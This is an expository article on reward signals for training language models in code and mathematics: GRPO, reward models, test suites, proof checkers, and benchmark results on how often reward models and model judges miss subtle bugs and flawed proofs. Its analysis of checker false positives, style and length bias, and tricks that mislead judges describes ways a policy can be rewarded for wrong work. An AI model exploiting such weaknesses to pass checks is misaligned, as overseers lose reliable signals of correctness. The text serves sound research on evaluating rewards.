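# Tests, Answer Checks and Proof Checkers as Training Rewards for Code and Mathematics

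## What a reward is and two ways to produce one

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring what it does and making the behaviour that scored well more frequent. Developers use it late in the training of a language model to improve the model's programming and mathematics. The model attempts a problem, the attempt gets a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters according to that number. The model in training is called the policy, a term from the older literature on reinforcement learning for a rule for choosing the next action. For a language model, the next action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

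A developer can produce the reward in two ways. A second neural network can rate how good the attempt looks, or an ordinary program can accept or reject the attempt by fixed rules, for instance by running the code the policy wrote. For code and mathematics, developers have largely switched from neural networks to ordinary programs, although these programs make mistakes too.

### From a score to a change in the model

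Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reduces the training loop to a short cycle: sample several answers to each of many questions, shift the model towards the correct ones, then go round again over the same questions. A common method for the middle step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the policy writes a group of attempts, 64 of them in that work. Each attempt *i* gets a reward $r_i$, and the procedure turns the reward into an advantage:

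$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here *m* is the mean of the rewards in the group and *s* is their standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When the reward is based only on the finished attempt, every token in it has the same advantage, so a good step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the error that caused the failure.

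Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two of them pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the mean is 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is the square root of the pass rate times the failure rate, here √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The two upward pushes add up to the same amount as the six downward ones. (These figures use the population standard deviation, the convention in *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control. Software that uses the sample version gets +1.62 and −0.54.)

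Two mechanisms keep the update small. The first compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability when the policy generated the attempt. Once the ratio passes a set limit in the desired direction, that token stops contributing to the update. The second is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen reference copy.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the problem contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. The policy therefore learns nothing from the reward on a problem it always fails, just as it learns nothing from the reward on one it always solves.

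Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes and, equally, to rare failures. If only one attempt in eight passes, it gets +2.65; if four pass, each gets +1. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove this effect, but Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that problems on which only one attempt found the answer, possibly the most instructive ones, then count for less.

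Within a group of attempts with pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage takes only two values, one for all correct attempts and one for all incorrect attempts. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that the method therefore doesn't favor any particular way of dividing attempts among the correct solutions. For example, a clear program and a tangled one in the same group get the same advantage if both pass.

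### How a reward model learns to score

The formula for the advantage is the same wherever the rewards come from. One source is a reward model, a neural network that reads a problem and a response and outputs a single score. Developers usually make one from an existing language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a number instead of the next token.

The training data are pairs. For each prompt *x* there are two responses, and a label records which of them was better: the chosen response $y_c$ or the rejected response $y_r$. Human labellers often supply the labels. The standard recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that the chosen response wins depends only on the difference between the two scores:

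$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the parameters θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With equal scores the probability is 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the order is the wrong way round by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly strong. This amounts to logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

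A score from such a model has no fixed zero. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score of 3 does not mean "correct". The loss contains no term for correctness and trains the model only to rank the answers in each pair as the labels do. Those labels have faults too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

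Even when the labels are sound, the score can follow surface features, because these correlate with quality in the data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count across open preference datasets in which the longer response won between 56 and 63 per cent of the comparisons. If the longer response won 60 per cent of the time and a reward model could detect only which response was longer, its loss would be lowest when it predicted exactly 60 per cent. To do that, it would have to give the longer response a bonus of log(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.4 points, whether that response was right or wrong. Training on a million more pairs from the same source would make the estimate of the bonus more precise but would not shrink the bonus.

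Real reward models detect far more than length, but they can still learn spurious features in subtler ways. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. The feature may predict the winner directly, as length does in the toy case, or it may vary together with a feature that matters and receive some of that feature's credit. The analysis concerns direct preference optimization, which trains the policy itself on the pairs with the same logistic loss, and it assumes a simple log-linear policy. Both effects depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, so adding more pairs from that distribution does not prevent them. Adding pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the spurious feature, with the winner drawn at random, can help.

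Mathematics is an awkward subject for this kind of training because checking an answer may take a calculation, while the amount of detail in a solution is easy to see. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress that the label records which response won but not why. They argue that a Bradley-Terry model, which gives its score without reasoning first, tends to score solutions by their detail instead of their correctness.

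A developer can skip the pairs and instead prompt a general language model to grade responses, with written instructions on what to look for. A language model used this way is called a model judge. One early and influential prompt includes an instruction not to let the length of a response influence the verdict, which suggests that its designers expected length to bias the grading. Reward models and model judges are both learned judges, meaning that a neural network computes the score from the text.

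### Three kinds of checker

A checker is a program that accepts or rejects a response by fixed rules. A reward that a checker computes is called a verifiable reward, and training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Checkers for mathematics and code differ in what they check the response against.

An answer checker compares the final answer with a stored reference answer. In Lambert's example, the policy is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It can reason at any length but must put its answer in a marked box. A short pattern-matching rule extracts the contents of the box, and the reward is 1 if they equal 77. The reasoning before the box does not affect the reward. The rule can only find an answer that is in the box. For this reason *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which trained a model to reason at length, added a second reward for following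 the required format and weighted it equally with the accuracy reward.

A test suite runs the policy's program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. For a function `fib(n)` that should return the *n*th Fibonacci number, Lambert gives three tests: `fib(0)` must return 0, `fib(1)` must return 1 and `fib(10)` must return 55. The reward is commonly 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. The suite needs no reference solution, and any program that returns the correct outputs for the chosen inputs passes, whether it uses a loop or recursion.

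A proof checker works on mathematics in a formal language such as Lean, where both the theorem and its proof are code. The theorem in that form is the formal statement. A very small example is

```lean
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by rfl
```

The part before `:=` states the claim, and `rfl` supplies the proof that both sides compute to the same thing. Lean rejects the line if the 4 is replaced with a 5. In Lean, a proposition is a type, in the programmer's sense of a category of values, and a proof is a value of that type. The programmer Dan Abramov explains that the type for 2 + 2 = 5 has no values, unless one cheats with `sorry`, a keyword that stands in for a missing proof. A small piece of software called the kernel checks the proof. According to *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, only the kernel has to be correct for a mathematician to trust the result, however a person or model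 came up with the proof.

Checkers can err in two directions. A false positive is a wrong response that the checker accepts. A false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, define the two rates as conditional probabilities:

$$\rho^+ = P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{wrong}), \qquad \rho^- = P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{correct})$$

An answer checker that compares strings produces a false negative when the reference answer is 1/2 and the policy writes 0.5. The false-positive rate depends on what the developer counts as wrong, which Gupta and Joshi point out is a choice. Accepting a correct number that rests on faulty reasoning is a false positive if the developer wanted valid reasoning, but not if only the number mattered. The terms fit a reward model less neatly because it outputs a continuous score, but they apply once someone sets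 a threshold or uses the model to choose between two responses.

### One wrong program under both kinds of reward

The following Python function should return the largest number in a list that has at least one element.

```python
def largest(xs):
    """Return the largest number in a non-empty list."""
    best = xs[0]
    for i in range(1, len(xs) - 1):
        if xs[i] > best:
            best = xs[i]
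    return best
```

The function has an off-by-one error. Python's `range` already excludes its upper limit, so the `- 1` makes the loop stop one element early and skip the last number of a longer list. Deleting the `- 1` fixes it.

A reward model reads this function without running it. The function has a sensible name, a description, tidy indentation and the shape of a standard solution, and it is almost identical to the correct version. A reward model built on a strong language model may well have learned to give this particular mistake a lower score, but the loss guarantees only a tendency to correctly rank pairs like those in the training data. Developers can choose pairs that make such mistakes easier to learn. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a reward model for code on pairs in which one program passed all its tests and the other failed at least one. They still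 saw a risk that plausible code with broken syntax would get unpredictably high scores, so they added a syntax check before the reward model. The function above would pass that check.

A test suite runs the function, and the outcome hangs on the inputs. Take these three tests:

```python
assert largest([3, 9, 4]) == 9
assert largest([5]) == 5
assert largest([1, 2, 7]) == 7
```

The first two tests pass because the largest number is not in the position the loop skips. The third fails because the function returns 2. A suite with only the first two would produce a false positive.

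The table shows the function in a group of four attempts, with their GRPO advantages. The reward-model scores are invented for illustration, but the test results are what the programs actually return.

| Attempt | Reward model: score, advantage | First two tests: reward, advantage | All three tests: reward, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function with the loop repaired | 2.2, +0.88 | 1, +0.58 | 1, +1.00 |
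| The function as shown | 2.1, +0.78 | 1, +0.58 | 0, −1.00 |
| `return max(xs)`, with no description | 1.2, −0.05 | 1, +0.58 | 1, +1.00 |
| `return xs[0]` | −0.5, −1.62 | 0, −1.73 | 0, −1.00 |

Training on the reward model's scores makes the buggy function more likely and a correct one-line solution slightly less likely. The two-test suite also reinforces the buggy function, just as strongly as the correct programs, because only the third test distinguishes it from them.

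A reward model also behaves differently from a test suite when every program in a group is wrong. A test suite gives eight wrong programs a score of zero each, so there is no update. A reward model will hardly ever give eight different texts the same score, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. Scores between 1.00 and 1.02 therefore yield advantages as large as the same pattern of scores between 1 and 3. The policy then moves towards whichever wrong program the reward model rated slightly higher than the rest.

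A careless test can also reject correct programs. Suppose the developer adds `assert largest([]) is None`, although the task specified a non-empty list. All four programs in the table crash on an empty list, so every reward is 0. The two correct programs become false negatives, and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

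## Testing whether reward models spot subtly wrong programs and answers

The table above uses invented reward-model scores for `largest`, the function that skips the last number. Researchers can measure how real reward models handle such cases. They take a problem with a correct response and obtain a second response that resembles it closely but contains an error. The reward model scores each response separately, and the researchers count how often the correct one gets the higher score. Over *N* pairs, with $y_c$ for the correct response and $y_r$ for the wrong one,

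$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,r_\theta(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r_\theta(x_i, y_{r,i})\,\big]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random scores give 50%. A careful tester also varies length and formatting independently of correctness, so that a reward model cannot find the right response by its looks.

The two responses need to be alike because a reward model can otherwise pick the correct one without detecting the error. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-BENCH*, point out that earlier benchmarks often paired a response from a strong language model with one from a weaker model. A reward model can judge such pairs correctly just by recognising the strong model's style.

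The same paper compares three closely matched explanations of Schrödinger's cat, scored by the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. A correct one-sentence explanation that uses the term "quantum superposition" got 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong, but only lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, higher than that of the correct explanation.

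### Correctness against style

RM-Bench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, has every response in three versions: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Three correct versions against three wrong ones make nine comparisons per problem. The benchmark sorts them by which response has the more elaborate style:

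| | Wrong response: short | Wrong response: detailed | Wrong response: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response: short | normal | hard | hard |
| Correct response: detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Correct response: detailed, Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

The code problems come from HumanEvalPack, a set of short programming exercises, and the mathematics problems come from MATH, a collection of competition questions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, attempted each problem several times. Liu and colleagues ran unit tests on the programs, compared the mathematical answers with a key, and kept one right and one wrong attempt per problem. That left 228 pairs for code and 529 for mathematics. GPT-4o wrote the two attempts in each pair separately, so they can differ in more than one place, unlike the sentences about the cat. It made the errors without being told to.

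GPT-4o then stripped the Markdown and wrote the summaries. Correct and incorrect solutions were nearly equal in length. In mathematics, both averaged about 320 tokens in the short version and 720 in the Markdown version.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall result among nearly 40 reward models. Averaged over mathematics, code, chat and safety, it ranked 89.0% of the easy comparisons correctly, 74.7% of the normal ones and 46.6% of the hard ones. Good results on safety questions raised the hard average. The model was right on only 28.4% of the hard mathematics pairs and 30.7% of the hard code pairs, so choosing the response it scored lower would have been right more often.

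Style bias explains only part of the errors. Across all nine comparisons, each style favors the correct response as often as the wrong one, so a bias toward Markdown should roughly cancel out. The same model still averaged only 60.6% in mathematics and 54.5% in code. None of the twenty best models reached 60% in code, and two fell just short of 50%.

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, seems to favour plainer text rather than long answers. It got 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones. Scoring style separately did not help much. Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity. Its correctness scores separated good responses from bad ones on the safety questions, but largely overlapped for right and wrong responses in mathematics and code.

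### One right answer among four

The models in RM-Bench date from 2024 or earlier. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. The reward model scores four responses to each prompt and succeeds only if the single correct one gets the highest score, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The 183 mathematics prompts come from people's conversations with chatbots and range from school geometry to college calculus and combinatorics. Earlier tests mostly reused prompts from public benchmarks, which may have been in a reward model's training data. The researchers used a majority vote among model answers to find candidate sets with one right and three wrong solutions, then checked every set by hand.

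Models that led the first RewardBench, a pairwise benchmark from 2024, scored 20 or more points lower on the new one. Mathematics had the second-lowest scores of its six domains, after precise instruction following, which includes demands such as answering without the letter "u". In the published ranking, no reward model scored above 70.5% in mathematics, and the good models with 8 billion parameters mostly scored just above 60%. Scores for model judges varied more widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right solution 81.1% of the time, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 53.4% of the time.

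Some of the fall comes from the format, which requires the correct response to score higher than three wrong ones. If a reward model ranked the correct response above any one wrong response 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would rank the correct response first in 0.9³ = 73% of the sets, a fall of 17 points on equally hard questions. Real mistakes are related, which makes the fall smaller, because one low score for the correct response can put it below all three wrong ones. A result of 70% in mathematics therefore corresponds to a pairwise accuracy between 70 and 89%, which is well above what RM-Bench found for most models but still far from reliable.

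### Programs from real repositories

RewardBench 2 has no section for code. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, May 2026) fills this gap with Themis-CodeRewardBench, a collection of about 8,900 pairs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. Each pair tests one of five criteria: functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. About 4,800 of the pairs test functional correctness, and most existing reward models do much better on these than on the other four criteria.

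Those 4,800 pairs come from six sources. RunBugRun supplies about half, each a contest submission before and after repair. HumanEvalPack supplies 628 pairs in which someone deliberately put a bug into a reference solution. MBPP+Fix (Hard) has only 37 pairs, but they are the closest to what a policy produces late in training, because the wrong program in each was written by a language model and passes most but not all of its tests.

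About 800 pairs come from GitHub. In each pair, the wrong program is a file before a developer's bug fix and the right one is the same file afterwards. Paul and colleagues took only fixes that changed a single file, ended up in a merged pull request and stayed in place. Several language models also had to agree that the change had one clear purpose, and a language model then wrote a task description to fit the file. The procedure runs no tests, so the labels rest on the developer's judgement and the models' agreement, and some pairs may be wrong.

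The table gives the percentage of pairs that some of the reward models ranked correctly. The first six rows show existing models, and Paul and colleagues trained the two Themis models.

| Reward model | All functional correctness | HumanEvalPack | RunBugRun | GitHub fixes | MBPP+Fix (Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 98.6 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 56.8 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 98.9 | 85.0 | 79.9 | 56.8 |
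| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 99.0 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 43.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3 | 98.9 | 84.9 | 77.5 | 37.8 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 84.8 | 99.2 | 86.3 | 58.1 | 70.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7 | 97.9 | 70.6 | 43.2 | 64.9 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 98.6 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 62.2 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 99.8 | 92.0 | 93.2 | 89.2 |

Many of the large existing models score between 80 and 89% on functional correctness overall, but most of the pairs behind that figure are contest code. On the GitHub fixes, the best existing model ranks one pair in five incorrectly, and AceMath-72B-RM, a model for mathematics, is not far above chance. Most models find the programs that pass most of their tests harder still, although 37 pairs are too few to distinguish models with similar scores. Each pair changes a score by 2.7 points and the standard error is about 8 points, so Skywork's 37.8% is not good evidence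 that it does worse than chance.

Reward models that write out a rating in words and numbers did badly. LMUnit, with 72 billion parameters, scored 39.1% on functional correctness. Paul and colleagues attribute the low scores to coarse ratings. Two nearly identical programs easily get the same rating, and a tie presumably counts as a failure here, since guessing would have scored 50%.

HumanEvalPack scores are no longer very informative about any of these models. A reward model with 4 billion parameters gets 98.1% and one with 72 billion gets 99.2%, a difference of seven pairs. AceCodeRM-32B gets 97.9% but ranks most of the GitHub fixes the wrong way round. The exercises are short and self-contained, and they are based on HumanEval, a Python benchmark from 2021 that has had years to spread through training data.

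How the wrong programs are made also seems to affect the scores. RM-Bench took its code problems from the same HumanEvalPack, and several reward models appear in both studies. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 54.1% on RM-Bench's code pairs but 95.9% on the HumanEvalPack pairs of Paul and colleagues, and InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 56.7% and 97.9%. The changes of style in RM-Bench explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. In the HumanEvalPack pairs, a person put a bug into a well-known solution, and the damaged line may stand out simply because it is unusual text. The wrong programs in RM-Bench are GPT-4o's own failed attempts, so there is no familiar original to compare them with. The programs that a reward model scores during training contain errors of this second kind, so near-perfect scores on planted bugs are a poor guide to how well it will do there.

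### Judging one program without its twin

A pairwise test is also lenient because a model can pass by picking the better of two programs without judging whether either is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked a small language model in November 2026 whether individual programs were correct. They started from MBPP, a set of 974 basic Python problems, and changed each reference solution in one place by swapping a comparison or arithmetic operator, shifting a constant or index by one, or dropping a condition. They kept a changed program, called a mutant, only if it failed at least one hidden test that the original passed. This gave 7,358 buggy programs for 726 problems.

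One of the problems asks for the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression. The two versions are

```python
def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    tn = a + (n - 1) * d    # reference
    return tn

def tn_ap(a, n, d):
    tn = a + (n - 2) * d    # mutant
    return tn
```

For a first term of 1, a step of 2 and *n* = 5, the reference returns 9 and the mutant 7.

Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a general coding model with 3 billion parameters, correctly labelled 62% of the held-out buggy programs and 71% of the correct ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups was 66.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. If its labels for the buggy and correct programs in a matching pair were independent, it would label both programs correctly in 44% of pairs (0.62 × 0.71), label both incorrectly in 11% (0.38 × 0.29), and give both the same label in the remaining 45%.

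Fine-tuning on 1,059 examples, about half of them buggy programs with an input that exposes the bug, raised the two rates to 66% and 80%. The fine-tuned model's most probable answer was still that the mutant above is correct, but three of eight sampled answers included an input on which the mutant fails. These figures come from a small model that gives verdicts, not a trained reward model, and a larger model would surely do better. Still, they suggest that much of the accuracy on planted bugs may depend on having the intact program for comparison.

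### How much better training data helps

The last two rows of the table provide the strongest counterevidence. Themis-RM-32B ranks 94.3% of the functional-correctness pairs correctly, 5.5 points more than the best existing model, which has more than twice as many parameters. Like the other models, it reads programs without running them, so a learned judge can evidently detect many more errors than most current ones do.

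Paul and colleagues trained the Themis models with the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier, plus two smaller terms that preserve the model's language ability and limit the size of its scores. The models differ from others mainly in their training data. Training started with about 110,000 preference pairs, mostly general ones, and continued with more than 350,000 pairs of programs. The second set contains about 127,000 changes from GitHub, 55,000 pairs in which a language model planted bugs in good code, repaired contest submissions, and 2,900 pairs whose worse program passes most of its tests. A prompt specifies which criterion the model should score by.

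Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and Themis-RM-8B make a fairly clean comparison because they are the same size and come from the same Qwen3 family of language models. The two do equally well on HumanEvalPack, but Themis-RM-8B leads by 12 points on the GitHub fixes. Liu and colleagues had seen a similar effect on a smaller scale in four reward models that differed in their preference data. With 60,000 training examples from each source, average accuracy on RM-Bench ranged from 52.2% to 60.1%.

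Two things weaken the reply. First, Paul and colleagues used the same search terms and a similar vote among language models to identify bug fixes on GitHub for both the training set and the benchmark. They kept the repositories separate, used training changes from before March 2019 and benchmark changes from June 2019 onward, and removed training examples whose prompts shared long phrases with the benchmark. Even so, the Themis models may have partly learned what this selection procedure favors. Second, the models lead by only a few points on RunBugRun, where they trained on a separate portion of the same source.

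With the same training data, accuracy on functional correctness also rises with model size, from 77.0% for the Themis model with 0.6 billion parameters to 94.3% for the one with 32 billion. The smallest Themis model scores slightly below the Skywork model of its size, which gets 78.5%. In mathematics, Malik and colleagues found that the underlying language model mattered far more than the choice between two general preference sets. Their reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat ones built on Llama models ten times as large. Neither preference set was designed to teach mathematical correctness, though, so this does not rule out an effect of training data like the one for code.

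The improvement does not extend to reward modelling in general. On RewardBench 2, Themis-RM-32B scores 72.3%, below the 76.9% of the much smaller Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Poor training data therefore explains part of the weakness on code, especially outside contests, but a developer has to collect the right training pairs for each kind of task.

### From ranking pairs to giving rewards

A reward model that does well on such a test may still make a poor reward, depending on how the developer uses its scores. The simplest use is best-of-*n*, sampling *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tried it with 113 reward models, each of which chose among 16 responses from the same language model to questions from seven benchmarks. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its choices. Scores on the mathematics section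 were especially good predictors of the quality of choices in mathematics and, perhaps surprisingly, in code.

RewardBench 2 resembles best-of-*n*, since both involve picking the best of several independent responses. Comparing near copies is a different task. Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 programs, written by several language models, for each of a set of contest problems, and ran the programs to see which were fully correct. Athene-RM-70B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B are less than half a point apart on functional-correctness pairs, but on a measure of how well the top ten places recover the correct Python programs, Skywork scored 91.4% and Athene 29.3%. The correlation between ranking and test results was 0.39 for Skywork and 0.13 for Athene. Even Themis-RM-32B reached only about 0.5.

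A likely reason is that any credit a reward model gives for style or general approach cancels out between two versions of one file, but not between programs by different authors. GRPO compares separate attempts at a problem, so ranking 40 programs is closer to training than comparing a file before and after a fix. Themis-RM-8B's 4-point lead over CodeScaler-8B on pairs also disappears in the ranking test, where both get about 96% in Python.

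Benchmark scores are less closely linked to the results of training. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench and the performance of the policies trained with them. The correlation is based on four reward models, has a *p*-value of 0.07, and uses the hard comparisons for mathematics but the normal ones for code. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that a very low score on RewardBench 2 was a warning sign of a poor policy. Above about 50%, the score made little difference to the resulting policy, and whether the reward model and the policy came from the same language model mattered more. When they did not, even top-ranked reward models often failed to improve the policy.

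A fixed set of pairs also doesn't test a reward model the way training does, because in training the policy moves towards whatever scores well. A partial substitute is a set of program pairs altered with tricks known to mislead judges. On the Python pairs in one such set, Paul and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward ranked 55.9% correctly, though it ranks 88.8% of the ordinary functional-correctness pairs correctly. Themis-RM-32B ranked 83.0% of the altered Python pairs correctly, so it still preferred the wrong program in about one pair in six.

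## Testing whether models spot flawed proofs

Many problems in mathematics ask for a proof, and a proof in ordinary language has no final answer to compare with a key. It is correct only if every step follows from the ones before it. The longer the proof, the harder it is for a judge to catch false steps without also rejecting correct proofs. A judge that wrongly objects to one sound step in a hundred will reject 26% of correct 30-step proofs (1 − 0.99³⁰). A more lenient judge will reject fewer correct proofs but is more likely to miss a false step.

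That step often reads just like the rest. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a solution to the last problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). An early part of the solution shows that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. A reader who only half remembers the earlier result will probably accept the lemma.

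Lean would reject the lemma, but it can only check proofs written in its own language. To check a proof written in ordinary prose, a developer needs a person or a model trained to judge proofs.

### How closely judges agree with experts

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, most at high-school level. Thirteen experts, who had taken part in the IMO or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it, labelled each proof as correct or incorrect and gave reasons. They did not know which model had written a proof, and they had the official solution where one existed. After the first few hundred proofs, they also saw a list of possible flaws generated by OpenAI's o4-mini, but no verdict. They judged 43% of the proofs correct. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions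 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

A second expert graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed with the first on 90.4% of them. If each expert errs independently at the same rate *p*, then (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904, so *p* is about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one expert had overlooked an error.

Dekoninck and colleagues then had models judge 292 of the proofs, 36% of which were correct. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the expert label.

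| Model judge | One verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3 | 90.8 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 88.1 |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8 | 88.1 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4 | 60.8 |

GPT-4.1 scored below the 64% that a judge would get by rejecting every proof. GPT-5 agreed with 89.3% of the labels, nearly matching the agreement between two experts. Some labels are wrong, so even a perfect judge would agree with only about 95% of them. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent of the experts' mistakes, its score would correspond to an error rate of about 6%. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because an error that one expert overlooks is likely to be hard for a model or a second expert to see too, so the true error rates of GPT-5 and the experts are probably higher.

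Training R1-Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the expert labels produced OPC-R1-8B and raised accuracy by 13 points. Some of that gain may be specific to this collection, because OPC-R1-8B was less accurate on proofs from elsewhere, though still more accurate than the original model.

Using a copy of the policy as the judge looks unwise. Four of the models both wrote and graded proofs, and three of them were least accurate on their own proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 85 to 88% of the other three models' proofs. A model can still benefit from grading its own proofs. When o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem and picked one by scoring each separately, the share of correct proofs rose from 26% to 36%. Comparing the proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%.

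### False positives in university mathematics

A model judge's average agreement with experts across all proofs can hide poor performance on flawed ones. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately. Its 272 problems come from ten university subjects, including analysis, algebra and graph theory. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven model judges then graded the same proofs.

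The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 had the pass rate closest to the experts', at 72.2%, but only because its errors largely cancelled out. It accepted 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones.

GPT-5.2 Pro was the best of the seven and still accepted 38.0% of the flawed proofs. Since it passed 74.1% of all proofs, about one in six of those it passed was flawed. These figures also imply that it agreed with the experts on about 82% of proofs. That is not far below GPT-5's result on the Open Proof Corpus, but two thirds of its mistakes were false positives. Some false positives are near misses, such as a proof that an expert scored 0.75 and a judge scored 0.9. But the leniency persisted when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a plain pass or fail, so the scoring scale does not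 explain it.

The errors also vary by subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick graded proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded about 0.15 lower than the experts, probably because the experts accepted standard steps without an explanation. Llama's and Qwen's grading, unlike GPT-5.2 Pro's, also correlated weakly (about 0.16) with how densely a proof used LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics.

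More detailed instructions made little difference. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second marking guide that told it to penalise advanced theorems used without derivation. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.69 under the general guide and 0.67 under the stricter one.

### When the statement to prove is false

Two of the QEDBench problems turned out to ask for a proof of something false, and they caused different kinds of trouble.

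In an abstract algebra problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 tried to prove the false statement by falsely claiming that *K*[*x*, *y*], the ring of polynomials in two variables, is a principal ideal domain. In such a ring, every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. The polynomials without a constant term form an ideal in *K*[*x*, *y*], but no single polynomial in that ideal generates both *x* and *y*, because their only common factors are constants. The expert gave the proof a score of 0. Nearly every model judge gave 0.9 to proofs of this statement, and GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument "mathematically sound and well-structured".

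The other problem concerns minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges that connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. It asks for a proof that such a tree is unique if and only if two properties hold, but one direction is false. Some solvers noticed this and gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as valid but awarded only 0.75, because the solution refuted the statement instead of proving it. Gemini 3 Pro took off a tenth for the same reason, even though it described the solver's insight as superior to the problem.

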